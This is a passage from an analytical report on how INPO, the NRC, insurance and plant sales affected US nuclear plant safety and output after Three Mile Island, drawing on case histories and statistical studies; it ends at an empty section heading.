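INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Every November its president gathered the chief executives of the 26 nuclear companies in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent (seven to ten sites) got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. At dinner with the wider conference, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

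INPO does not publish the grades, but it warns the NRC of serious problems at particular plants. The secrecy probably makes companies more candid. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether plants with bad grades improved faster than they would have anyway.

### Training and shared experience

INPO also runs the board that accredits companies' training programmes. Five members decide each case, and three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. Programmes must renew their accreditation every six years, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive interviewed in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). He called accreditation the only INPO task directly tied to NRC regulation. The NRC checks each year that the accreditation process satisfies the NRC's training rule.

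INPO's other main task is to spread the lessons of accidents and near misses. According to Devanney, a critic of the NRC, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure about 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island. A supervisor there worked out what was happening and prevented any damage, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. INPO now collects reports of such events and sends recommendations to other plants.

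The NRC expanded its own notices after the accident, so plants had two sources of warnings. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear (Information) Power*, notes that INPO also shares solutions that worked. But he found that very few of the events in NRC notices were new, which suggests that plants often didn't keep acting on the warnings they received.

### Insurance and shared liability

INPO membership is legally voluntary, but insurance puts strong pressure on companies to stay. Nuclear companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that covers their own losses from damage, decontamination and interrupted power. It charges less for sites with top INPO grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. None had tried by the time the oil spill commission reported, and the commission expected the insurer to quickly consider dropping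 any company that left.

A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act, governs compensation for harm to the public. Devanney argues that it created INPO by making every owner liable for every other owner's accident, which he calls a "suicide pact". According to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), private insurance at the time covered the first $160 million. Owners then owed up to $5 million for each of their reactors, or about $500 million in total, and had no liability beyond that.

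These sums were too small for an accident at one plant to ruin the other owners. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that each reactor had a 0.03 per cent chance of an accident each year. With 100 reactors, the chance of an accident somewhere in the country was about 3 per cent a year, so the expected cost to an owner was about $150,000 per reactor a year, compared with an average private insurance premium of $800,000.

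Owners had much more to lose from what the government might do after another accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* cites a 1995 study which found that over 90 per cent of existing plants' expected profits disappeared during the tighter regulation that followed the 1979 accident. It also says that the industry organised itself to head off harsher government action. If so, the regulator deserves some credit for INPO's existence.

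The $5 million payment was also the same for safe and dangerous reactors. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how long an average owner would wait to install a new safety system costing up to $17 million. With a payment of $65 million, the wait was 3.6 years if all owners paid the same, and 1.7 years if installing the system cut an owner's payment by 30 per cent. The model depends on guesses about accident risk, but it supports INPO's practice of giving insurers a way to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

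Modest discounts alone are probably a weak incentive, though losing insurance altogether would be far more serious. Private liability insurers already adjusted premiums for safety, from 20 per cent below the standard rate to 30 per cent above. On an average premium, the difference between the lowest and highest rates was $400,000 a year. At the prices Dubin and Rothwell used, that would buy about seven hours of replacement electricity for a shut-down plant.

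### What the NRC did after 1979

After Three Mile Island, the NRC adopted an action plan and hired 146 inspectors, and Congress gave it more money. New federal standards required evacuation plans and set harsher penalties for safety violations. The agency also ordered every plant to install computer displays of key safety information, build emergency centres, and write procedures that operators could follow without first diagnosing the fault.

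These orders were mandatory, but the NRC negotiated a schedule with each plant instead of setting a common deadline. Ten years after the accident, *Peach Bottom* (1989), an NRC status list, still showed that plant's control room improvements and safety display as outstanding. New equipment therefore reached plants gradually, and any benefit from it would have been spread over the same decade as INPO's.

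Unlike INPO, the NRC can fine a company or close its plant. According to The Nation, the agency's fines and citations fell markedly in the late 1990s, after Congress threatened its budget. The median plant still had no scrams in 2000. This is some evidence that plants no longer needed frequent fines to run reliably, although the NRC's power to close them may have kept them reliable.

### Peach Bottom

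The clearest evidence on how INPO and the NRC depended on each other comes from Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, a confidential history of the plant's problems. A Philadelphia Electric executive forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found declining performance and told the chief executive | |
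| December 1985 | Evaluated the plant again and gave it the lowest grade, 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Criticised the plant's management; its top staff official wrote to the chief executive |
| October–November 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 | Its chairman met the chief executive privately |
| 24 March 1987 | | Heard that control room operators had been sleeping on duty |
| 31 March 1987 | | Ordered the plant to shut down |
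| September 1987 | Evaluated the plant and gave it a 5 again | Rejected the company's claim that the problems were confined to the plant |
| January 1988 | Told the board that the company needed major changes | |
| April 1989 | | Allowed the plant to restart |

INPO identified Peach Bottom's decline 27 months before the shutdown, but could not make the company correct it. The oil spill commission says that an INPO grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom was still allowed to run for about 15 months after the evaluation that gave it a 5. The NRC ordered the shutdown a week after it heard about the sleeping operators. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the one reactor still running had 36 hours to stop.

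The NRC had not been quick before then either. *Enforcement History*, an agency memorandum by Gallo, lists serious enforcement actions against the plant from April 1981 onwards. The decisive information came from six engineers, not from either body's inspectors. The company had hired the engineers from General Electric in late 1986, one for each shift, to make the operators more professional. They reported the misconduct to managers, and when nothing changed they told the NRC. Managers' internal interviews later included an account of everyone in the control room being asleep at once.

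INPO had more influence after the shutdown. Pate blamed senior management and asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Two months later the company announced a new president and a new head of nuclear operations (Philadelphia Electric Company, *PE Elects President and Top Nuclear Officer*, 1988). The oil spill commission credits INPO with helping to force out the old leadership, and says this did much to establish INPO's authority in the industry.

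But the company could not restart the plant without the NRC's approval, so it had a pressing reason to satisfy its critics. The same executives had resisted INPO's advice for more than two years while the plant was free to run. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it, and this case fits that argument.

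The two bodies sometimes put conflicting pressure on plants. The company had added layers of auditors and advisers in response to the NRC's demands for independent checks. Pate thought there were now too many, and that they weakened the authority of the managers who ran the plant.

Peach Bottom probably makes INPO look weaker than it usually was. If a company fixed its plant after a private warning, the NRC had no reason to close it, and few outsiders heard of the case. To estimate how often INPO succeeded alone, researchers would need INPO's grades for all plants, including those that improved quietly.

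### Davis-Besse

In 2002 Davis-Besse, the plant that had survived the forerunner of the Three Mile Island accident, came close to a serious accident. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel and corroded the steel. The hole was 4 by 5 inches and 6 inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and only the vessel's stainless steel liner still held in the cooling water there.

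NRC investigators found that signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998 and that the company had missed several chances to find it. The NRC missed these chances too, even though it had an inspector stationed at the plant. In 2000, the plant showed that inspector a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel (included in GAO 2004).

INPO diagnosed the cause only after the discovery. In a confidential report leaked to the New York Times, it blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

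The two bodies both failed partly because they relied on the same judgement. In 1993 the industry concluded that plants would notice such leaks before they did much damage, and the NRC agreed, according to the agency's brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force later blamed the agency, the owner and the industry for not following up earlier experience.

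Shared assumptions greatly reduce the value of having two inspectors. Suppose each body misses one serious problem in ten. If they miss problems independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. If half of each body's misses come from an assumption they share, both will miss about one in nineteen.

### INPO, the NRC or both

Devanney gives INPO most of the credit for improvements at nuclear plants. He argues that its inspectors were experienced operators who knew where to look for problems, while the NRC's mostly checked paperwork, and that the NRC "could disappear tomorrow" without making plants run any worse. He also criticizes INPO as a bloated monopoly controlled by the big utilities, and concedes that much of the rise in capacity factors in the 1980s came from growing demand for electricity.

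The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, also gives INPO a great deal of credit. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), he says that today's safety and reliability are "possible because of what INPO does", and that its reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's. This carries less weight than praise from a rival overseer normally would, because it supports his own policy: he has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify cutting NRC inspections. Place, who works for INPO, gives "the bulk of the credit" to utility staff.

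The argument for crediting the NRC is that it could force companies to act. It ordered equipment that they might have delayed for years, and it closed Peach Bottom when INPO could not. The oil spill commission took the middle position that self-policing works as a supplement to government regulation. It cited a programme, begun in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the agency responsible ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

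Peach Bottom is hard to reconcile with Devanney's view that the NRC is dispensable, at least for a company determined to ignore its peers. It also counts against crediting the NRC alone, since the agency's own warnings had failed too. A better test would be to follow many plants and record which body had criticised each one, because the three positions predict different results.

| Who criticised the plant | If INPO did most | If the NRC did most | If each needed the other |
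|---|---|---|---|
| INPO only | Large improvement | Little | Little |
| NRC only | Little | Large improvement | Little |
| Both | Large improvement | Large improvement | Large improvement |

The first two rows matter most, but they may contain few plants, because INPO and the regulator tend to notice the same problems. Researchers would need INPO's confidential grades to fill in those rows, and would have to compare plants with equally bad records to allow for regression to the mean.

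Even that test would miss INPO's effect on the industry as a whole, such as the fear of a bad grade. Measuring that effect would require comparing members with American plants outside INPO, but according to INPO, every company licensed to build or run a commercial plant has been a member continuously.

A cut in NRC inspections may provide a partial test of Devanney's claim. The head of the industry's policy organisation said in May 2026 that the agency's routine inspections would fall by 40 per cent, Power Magazine (2026) reports. If plants together have about 50 scrams a year, as in 2007, detecting a 30 per cent rise would take roughly four years of data from before the cut and four from after. Finding no rise would suggest that the lost inspections had done little to prevent scrams. It would not prove that INPO could manage without the NRC, because the NRC will still be able to close plants.

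### New reactor companies

Companies developing new kinds of reactor could eventually provide the missing comparison with non-members, because some have not joined INPO. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors.

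INPO had 11 reactor vendors in its supplier programme and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. But only operating members are comparable to the utilities that INPO evaluates, because supplying reactors is different from operating them. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first developer of an advanced reactor to join as an operating member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) gives 2030 as the expected completion date for the company's first plant, in Wyoming.

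A comparison would then take years. Suppose ten new reactors were inside INPO and ten outside, and those outside had 0.5 scrams a year each, about the average for American plants in 2007. A standard test would need about nine years of data to detect the effect if membership halved that rate, and about thirty if membership cut it by 30 per cent. New designs may have more scrams at first, which would shorten the time needed.

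The companies that join will also differ from those that stay out. TerraPower is building a large plant for the electricity grid, while several of the others plan much smaller reactors. Cautious companies may be more likely to join, and insurers may press the rest to follow, which would leave fewer companies outside for comparison. Some of the pilot companies are seeking authorisation from the Department of Energy instead of an NRC licence. If their reactors performed badly, the cause could be the lack of INPO membership, the lack of NRC oversight or the reactor design.

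## Unplanned reactor shutdowns after Three Mile Island

A comparison with reactors outside INPO will not be possible for years, but researchers can compare the plants that were running in 1979 with their own earlier records. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) made this comparison for 47 American plants from 1976 to 1991. It measured the risk of an unplanned outage, a shutdown forced by a malfunction or an error. More than 70 per cent of these outages began with a scram.

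The sample includes every plant of more than 200 megawatts that was in commercial operation before 1976. Because the same plants appear throughout, the many new reactors of the 1980s do not affect the results, though they do complicate the capacity factor figures.

### Runs between shutdowns

David and his co-authors divided each plant's history into runs, each lasting from one shutdown to the next. The 5,349 runs fall into three periods: before the reforms, during a transition, and after the reforms. The outage rates below are calculated from the paper's counts and average run lengths.

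| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,967 | 2,081 | 1,301 |
| Average length of a run, in days | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Unplanned outages per year of running | 10.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| – from equipment failure | 8.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| – from operator error | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| – from other or unknown causes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Counting outages per calendar year would exaggerate the improvement, because the plants ran about 75 per cent of the time in the first period and only 67 per cent in the last.

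Most of the fall in unplanned shutdowns came from equipment breaking down less often, although the NRC's action plan concentrated on operator error. Shutdowns caused by operator error fell by about three quarters, more steeply than those caused by equipment failure, but they were never common, so they account for less than a fifth of the total fall.

### The proportional hazards model

Even the rate per year of running can mislead, because risk varies within a run. It tends to be high in the first days after a restart, then settles, then rises again if the run is very long. A plant that restarts less often will look safer even if nothing about its equipment or staff has changed. To allow for this, David and colleagues used a proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive:

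h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(α + β·x)

- h(t) is the hazard, the risk of an unplanned outage at a given moment for a reactor that has already run for t days.
- h₀(t) is the baseline, the way risk rises and falls over the course of a run. The model assumes that this pattern has the same shape at every plant but does not specify the shape in advance.
- α is the term of interest. Each plant has a separate value in each period, which raises or lowers its risk by a fixed proportion throughout the run.
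- x describes the circumstances of the run: the time since the plant last refuelled, the length of the shutdown just before, and whether the plant was in its first year of operation. β measures how much each of these matters.

If a plant's α falls by 0.67 between two periods, its risk is multiplied by e^−0.67, or 0.51, at every point in a comparable run.

About a third of the runs ended in a planned shutdown, usually for refuelling or maintenance. Nobody knows when those reactors would otherwise have had an unplanned shutdown, so the model uses only the fact that they had run that long without one.

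Average risk fell to 0.80 of its 1976–79 level in 1980–85 (95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.87) and to 0.51 in 1986–91 (0.46 to 0.56). This 49 per cent fall is smaller than the 59 per cent fall in the simple outage rate, partly because of the adjustments and partly because the model averages across plants instead of outages, which gives the worst plants less weight.

Risk fell at all but three of the plants with data for both periods. The fall was statistically significant at 27 plants, and no plant had a significant increase. Chance cannot explain a change this large and widespread, but its cause still has to be established.

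### Improvement that sped up

David and his co-authors give two reasons for thinking that the reforms after Three Mile Island played a major part. One is timing. Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and more slowly after about ten years, as crews run out of easy lessons. But these plants improved faster as they aged. Measured between the midpoints of the periods, risk fell by about 4 per cent a year at first and 7 per cent a year later, when most of the plants were entering their second decade. The reforms took years to carry out, so one would expect their effect to be delayed.

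The acceleration accounts for only part of the improvement. Risk would have fallen to about 0.61 by 1986–91 if it had kept falling at its earlier pace, and would have stayed at 0.80 if learning had stopped after 1985. It actually fell to 0.51, so steady or slowing learning leaves between 0.10 and 0.29 of the total fall of 0.49 unexplained. The reforms may also deserve some credit for the earlier part of the fall, but the timing argument does not show this.

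The study has just one period before the accident, so it cannot show how fast risk was already falling before 1979. Plants installed most of the NRC-ordered equipment in the early 1980s, and new equipment often causes faults at first. Those faults may have raised the outage rate in the transition years, 1980–85. If so, some of the faster improvement afterward came only from those faults ending.

### The largest gains at the worst plants

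The other argument is that risk fell most at the plants that had been worst. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk in 1976–79, 12 had a statistically significant fall, compared with only three of the 15 safest by the paper's count. INPO and the NRC would both have focused on plants with unusually many scrams, so this pattern looks like the result of their attention.

But the pattern depends on measuring the fall in absolute terms. The paper expresses each plant's risk as a multiple of the 1976–79 average. Palisades, in Michigan, had the highest risk, which fell from 2.13 to 0.89. Point Beach 1, in Wisconsin, was among the safest, and its risk fell from 0.34 to 0.13. The absolute fall was about six times as large at Palisades, but the percentage fall was slightly smaller, at 58 per cent compared with 62 per cent at Point Beach 1.

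Only Palisades had a statistically significant fall in outages. Point Beach 1 had so few outages that even a cut of more than half could have been chance. Counting significant results therefore favours plants that began with many outages, where an improvement is easier to detect.

Across the whole sample, the worst plants improved somewhat more in percentage terms. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each plant and exclude Browns Ferry 1, which did not run in the last period.

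| Plants, by risk in 1976–79 | Average risk, 1976–79 | Average risk, 1986–91 | Fall | Fall expected if every plant truly improved equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 riskiest | 1.58 | 0.67 | 58% | 53% |
| 17 in the middle | 1.10 | 0.57 | 48% | 50% |
| 15 safest | 0.56 | 0.34 | 40% | 43% |

The last column allows for regression to the mean. The width of the paper's confidence intervals implies that luck accounts for a little under a fifth of the spread between plants. Even if true risk had fallen by the same percentage at every plant, the riskiest plants would have appeared to improve by about 53 per cent and the safest by about 43 per cent. This difference of about 10 points is more than half of the observed gap in improvement between the two groups.

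The rest of the gap may reflect extra attention from INPO and the NRC. It may also reflect real but temporary problems, such as a faulty pump that a plant's owner would have replaced after a few years anyway.

### The reply on regression to the mean

David and his co-authors called this objection "highly implausible" in a footnote. They asked why, if luck were the explanation, only the riskiest plants moved towards the average while the safest had remarkably stable records.

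The reply is unconvincing because average risk halved, and a general fall can hide an upward drift in recorded risk at the safest plants. Suppose a plant's true risk was 0.50 in 1976–79, but good luck gave it a recorded risk of 0.35. If its true risk then fell by 40 per cent, to 0.30, and its luck was ordinary, its recorded risk would fall only from 0.35 to 0.30, and the plant would look stable.

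The three plants whose recorded risk rose were Oyster Creek, Nine Mile Point 1 and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. All three were among the six safest in 1976–79, so regression to the mean would tend to raise their recorded risk. It may not be the whole explanation, since the company that owned Three Mile Island also owned Oyster Creek and had unusual difficulties after the accident.

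The spread between plants is further evidence that reform did not bring the worst plants closer to the rest. The riskiest plant had more than eight times the risk of the safest in both 1976–79 and 1986–91. Across all the plants, the proportional spread hardly changed.

This does not cast doubt on the overall improvement, because the researchers did not choose these plants for their bad records, and the 1976–79 average, based on over a thousand outages, owes very little to luck. But a roughly equal percentage fall at good and bad plants suggests industry-wide causes, such as common rules, shared advice or better parts, more than special pressure on the worst performers.

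### Credit for the NRC or for INPO

The paper's abstract says that "NRC-led efforts" to improve safety were followed by large reductions in risk. The discussion is more cautious, saying that the results cannot definitively show how much of the change came from the reforms, and it names INPO's programmes alongside the NRC's. The caution is right because the model includes no measure of what either body did, so its estimates would be the same whether the NRC, INPO or neither was responsible for the reductions.

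INPO plausibly deserves some credit for the fall in equipment failures. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, a conference paper from the mid-1980s, reports that the most frequent causes of scrams were problems in the turbine-generators and in the pumps and pipes that supply them with steam and return the water. INPO teams visited plants with few scrams and compiled more than 100 techniques and design changes that other plants could copy. This work came just before the improvement sped up, and it dealt with the kind of failure that accounts for most of the fall.

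A researcher could test INPO's contribution by checking when each plant adopted those changes and whether scrams from the affected equipment then fell faster than other scrams. No one seems to have done this. Plant owners also had their own reasons to fix unreliable turbines, since a plant earns nothing while it is shut down.

Management evidently mattered a great deal. Brunswick 2 and Cooper were reactors of similar size and age from the same manufacturer, but Brunswick 2 had four times Cooper's risk in 1976–79. In 10 of the 11 cases where one company ran two or three reactors in the sample at the same site, their risks did not differ significantly. Those reactors were usually near-identical, which explains some of the similarity. At Peach Bottom, where managers had resisted INPO's advice for years, risk fell by only about 13 per cent at one reactor and 24 per cent at the other, far less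 than average. One would expect this if outside advice helped only the companies that took it, though a badly run plant might have improved slowly with or without INPO.

### The accident as a natural experiment

Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treated Three Mile Island as a natural experiment, a sudden outside event that changed plant owners' circumstances without their having chosen it. They argued that the accident caused an unexpected and permanent tightening of regulation, and used monthly records from 1975 to 1993 to study how owners responded.

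In their model, an owner decides each month whether to run the reactor, shut it for maintenance or refuelling, or close it for good. Running for longer brings in more revenue but makes a breakdown more likely. The researchers used owners' actual decisions to infer the profits and costs that would make those decisions sensible. After the accident, owners behaved as though running a reactor imprudently had become much more expensive. This is some evidence that outside pressure changed how they ran their plants, not just how much paperwork they did.

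The accident led the NRC to tighten its safety rules, but it also made the state commissions that set electricity prices less willing to let companies pass on their costs to customers. A company that can no longer charge customers for its mistakes has a strong reason to prevent breakdowns, whatever the safety regulator does. The natural experiment also has no comparison group, because both changes affected the industry nationwide.

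Rust and Rothwell attribute the fall in scrams to regulation, technological progress, and learning, both at individual plants and across the industry. Learning across the industry is hard to separate from INPO's work, since spreading lessons between plants was one of its main jobs.

After the accident, plants had fewer forced outages but spent a larger share of their time in them, because each one lasted longer. This could mean that the remaining faults were more serious, or that owners and inspectors had become more careful about restarting. More careful restarts would be good for safety, but an owner looking only at lost output would see the longer outages as a decline in performance.

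### What predicted a plant's scrams

If NRC enforcement reduced scrams, plants that the agency had recently penalised should have improved more than others. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and elsewhere tested this in two NRC-funded studies.

The first study, published in 1990, seemed to support crediting the regulator. *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants*, by Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, found that plants with more major violations in 1984 and 1985 had fewer scrams in 1985–87. Plants whose owners had earned higher profits a few years earlier also had fewer scrams, perhaps because those owners could afford better maintenance. But the analysis reports 31 coefficients from only 48 plants and does not account for each plant's previous number of scrams. Marcus, Nichols and colleagues describe the results as tentative.

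In a second study, *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (1992), Nichols, Marcus and colleagues tried to predict scrams at 58 plants in 1987–88 from the plants' earlier scrams, violations, NRC ratings, finances and spending. The only good predictor was the number of scrams in 1985–86. Enforcement had no discernible effect, even when they left the earlier scrams out of the analysis.

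Plants with more major violations in 1985 did have fewer safety system failures in 1987–88, by about 9 per cent for each violation. Nichols and colleagues suggest that companies reduce scrams without prompting, because a shutdown forces them to buy expensive replacement power, but might neglect backup systems that do not affect output. On this view, the NRC matters most where owners gain least from making improvements themselves. Figures from the 1996 study fit the first part of this explanation, since the reduction in unplanned outages at the 27 plants with significant improvements saved $48 million a year in replacement power.

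The evidence that NRC enforcement improved safety is weaker. Plants with poor NRC ratings later had more safety system failures, and plants with more violations later had higher radiation exposure. Enforcement may have corrected some problems and only identified others.

Both studies compare plants that the NRC penalised more with plants that it penalised less. If the threat of a shutdown made every plant more careful, this comparison would not show that effect. INPO's effect is missing altogether because the second study used only public data and INPO's grades were confidential.

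### What outage risk leaves out

David and his co-authors point out a weakness in their own measure. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk in the sample in 1976–79, a quarter of the average, yet it had the same flaw in a cooling system valve that played a major part in the accident at the neighboring reactor. A regulator who ranked plants by outage risk would have inspected it last.

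The 1990 study by Marcus and colleagues shows the same problem across many plants. Scrams had a correlation of 0.68 with events that the NRC considered significant, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Their correlation with safety system failures was −0.17, which is close enough to zero to be chance, so scrams were no guide to the state of the backup systems.

David and his co-authors think it unlikely that U.S. plants reduced scrams by letting reactors run further outside normal conditions before shutting down, because the NRC was watching closely and from 1984 required plants to report every event that activated their safety systems. Better instruments did prevent some false alarms, which the researchers count as a real gain because even an unnecessary scram stresses the equipment.

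### Why core damage cannot settle the matter

The obvious alternative is to count the accidents that the reforms were meant to prevent, but these are too rare to show clearly whether the risk fell. Suppose, in round numbers, that American plants had completed 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident and have completed 4,000 since, with one damaged core in the first period and none in the second. If the risk had never changed, the single accident would have had an 11 per cent chance (500 ÷ 4,500) of falling in the first period, which is too high for most researchers to accept the record as evidence of a change. Even the 11 per cent figure overstates the evidence for the reforms, because the accident itself determined where the first period ends.

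If the risk was small to begin with, a long record without accidents is also weak evidence that it fell. Dubin and Rothwell assumed a yearly risk of 0.03 per cent per reactor. The chance of no accident in 4,000 reactor-years is 30 per cent if the risk stayed at that level and 55 per cent if the reforms halved it. Someone who first thought these two cases equally likely should now put the chance that the risk was halved at about 65 per cent.

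Reliably detecting such a halving would take about 157,000 reactor-years of data before the reform and as many after it, by the same calculation used for airline accidents. A fleet of 100 reactors would take nearly 1,600 years to accumulate the data for each period.

Disasters worse than Three Mile Island are rarer still. Rust and Rothwell cite a 1986 NRC estimate that the United States had a 12 per cent chance of a severe or catastrophic accident in the next 20 years. The NRC did not count Three Mile Island as such an accident. Even if the estimate was right and no plant improved, there was an 88 per cent chance of 20 years without one.

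## Plant sales, mergers and closures in the United States

In 1991, the last year covered by the outage study by David and his co-authors, regulated utilities still owned every American nuclear plant. Over the next two decades, plants came to run for much more of the year. During that time, almost half of the reactors passed to companies that earned money only from the power they sold, a few firms acquired large fleets, and owners closed some weak plants. Each of those three changes could have improved the industry's figures without any help from INPO or the NRC.

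### How plants came to be sold

*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) explains why a regulated utility gained little from running a reactor well. State commissions set the utility's prices to cover its running costs and a return on its investments. If a reactor broke down, the utility ran more expensive power stations and customers usually paid the difference. Commissions could refuse to let the utility pass on this cost, and Rust and Rothwell thought they became more willing to do so after Three Mile Island. Davis and Wolfram say refusals remained rare because commissions could not easily tell bad management from bad luck and did not want to appear to be pressuring a plant to run unsafely.

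Some states tried rewarding plant owners instead. From 1988 the owner of Diablo Canyon, in California, earned a fixed price for every kilowatt-hour the plant produced, and its capacity factor rose substantially. By the end of 1990 sixty reactors in sixteen states were under some kind of incentive scheme, and the results were mixed.

Wider reform followed a 1992 energy law and an order from the federal energy regulator, according to *Electricity Market Restructuring and Investment in Nuclear Power Generation* (Tsai, 2011). Several states opened their wholesale power markets to competition and pressed utilities to sell their power stations. Between July 1999 and October 2007, 48 of the country's 103 working reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Each extra hour of running at a typical two-reactor plant was then worth about $120,000, nearly all of it profit.

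Some of these sales changed the source of a plant's income more than its management. FirstEnergy had run four reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania since a merger in 1997, and moved them to its unregulated business in 2005. In January 2001, fourteen other reactors went to Exelon, which the two sellers' parent companies had formed by merging.

Ownership also became concentrated. In the mid-1990s the average reactor shared its operator with fewer than three others. By the end of 2009 it shared its operator with more than six others, and Entergy, Exelon and NextEra together operated about a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

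### The gain at sold reactors

Davis and Wolfram used monthly output from 1970 to 2009 for the 103 reactors, a total of 36,667 observations. They measured output as a percentage of what each reactor would produce if it ran continuously at its original design capacity. This measure differs slightly from the capacity factor because it can exceed 100 percent if an owner modifies a reactor to produce more power.

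Their model is a difference-in-differences comparison of sold and unsold reactors:

output = reactor effect + month effect + age + β·Sold

As in the earlier model of crew training, the first two terms remove permanent differences between reactors and changes common to all of them, including those from industry-wide work by INPO and the NRC. β is the estimated gain from a sale. The table gives results from several versions of the model, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

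| Version | Gain, in percentage points | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Month effects only | 6.5 | 4.1 to 8.9 |
| Month and reactor effects | 10.4 | 6.3 to 14.5 |
| Month and reactor effects, and age (main estimate) | 10.2 | 6.3 to 14.1 |
| Main estimate without the Northeast | 11.0 | 5.7 to 16.3 |
| Main estimate without ten reactors that were shut for a year or more in 1996–98 | 8.2 | 4.5 to 11.9 |
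| Main estimate with separate terms for those shutdowns and the three years after them | 7.4 | 4.5 to 10.3 |

Accounts of the study differ on whether the gain was 10 per cent or 10 percentage points. The abstract gives 10 per cent, as does the abstract of the version Davis and Wolfram published in 2012. NBER, which circulated the paper, gives 10 percentage points in its summary, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011). The summary has the correct unit, because the paper itself states that the estimates are percentage points. Unsold reactors averaged 87 per cent in 2000, and for a reactor at that level, 10.2 points is a gain of about 12 per cent.

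### Whether the sold reactors would have caught up anyway

The estimate rises from 6.5 to 10.4 when the model includes reactor effects, because the sold reactors had performed worse than the others in the 1980s and 1990s. The larger figure includes both the closing of that gap and the lead that the sold reactors then took. It is right only if those reactors would have stayed behind without the sale.

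There is reason to doubt that. The sold group's output dipped in 1996–98, when ten American reactors, seven of them later sold, were shut for at least a year. NRC inspectors found dozens of problems at several plants in those years. The group's output began to climb sharply in the late 1990s, before most of the sales. Some of that climb was probably recovery from the shutdowns, and if owners overhauled the plants to satisfy the NRC, the regulator deserves part of the credit.

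Davis and Wolfram keep the long shutdowns in their main estimate because they think avoiding them is part of what a profit-seeking owner does. That is reasonable for forecasting what sales will achieve, but less so for dividing credit for past gains. Even their strictest estimate shows a gain of 7.4 points, so recovery from long shutdowns does not explain most of the gain.

Davis and Wolfram also considered whether buyers had picked the reactors with the most room to improve. States mostly decided for all their reactors at once. Michigan was the only state where some reactors changed hands and others did not, and leaving it out barely changes the result. The states that reformed their markets tended to have liberal politics and expensive electricity. Expensive electricity could be a sign of badly run nuclear plants, though Davis and Wolfram argue that it depended more on a state's mix of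 power stations.

Their daily data, which begin in 1999 and so leave out the bad years, imply a gain of about 6 points. The sales probably raised output by 6 to 10 points.

### New incentives or larger fleets

A company with many reactors can employ its own refuelling specialists and share good ideas among its plants. FirstEnergy's managers held a conference call every morning to discuss problems at all their plants. To separate this benefit from the effect of the sale, Davis and Wolfram controlled for the number of other reactors that the same company operated. They could separate the two because some companies merged without selling to the market, and because Entergy ran both reactors that sold to the market and reactors that did not.

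When fleet size was included, the estimated effect of a sale fell from 10.2 to 7.8 points, and each additional reactor in the fleet added 0.48 points. Larger fleets therefore account for about a quarter of the gain at sold reactors, or closer to a third when fleet size is measured in plants instead of reactors. Consolidation seems to have mattered more at the biggest companies than Davis and Wolfram suggest when they say it explains "very little" of the increase. Exelon operated 17 reactors, so each had 16 others in its fleet. At 0.48 points each, those 16 would add 7.7 points, about as much as the sale itself.

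The fleet effect is uncertain, however, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 1 point per reactor. Among reactors that utilities never sold, the effect was larger, at 0.87 points, and statistically significant, which suggests the benefit is real and does not depend on market prices. Owning more reactors of the same design brought no clear extra advantage, so the gain probably came more from general management than from technical knowledge of one design.

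INPO had been spreading good practice between plants for twenty years when the sales began, yet the reactors that utilities were about to sell still lagged. Exelon told New Jersey regulators in 2005 that nobody could run a nuclear plant well just by reading procedures. The company was arguing for a merger, but unsold reactors hardly improved in the 2000s, which gives its claim some support. A more motivated or more experienced owner could apparently get a good deal more output from a reactor than shared advice alone had achieved.

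A large fleet did not guarantee safety. FirstEnergy had been running Davis-Besse for more than four years when the hole in the plant's reactor lid was discovered in 2002. The plant had not yet begun selling at market prices, so a regulated owner could evidently put production ahead of safety too.

### Refuelling and running time

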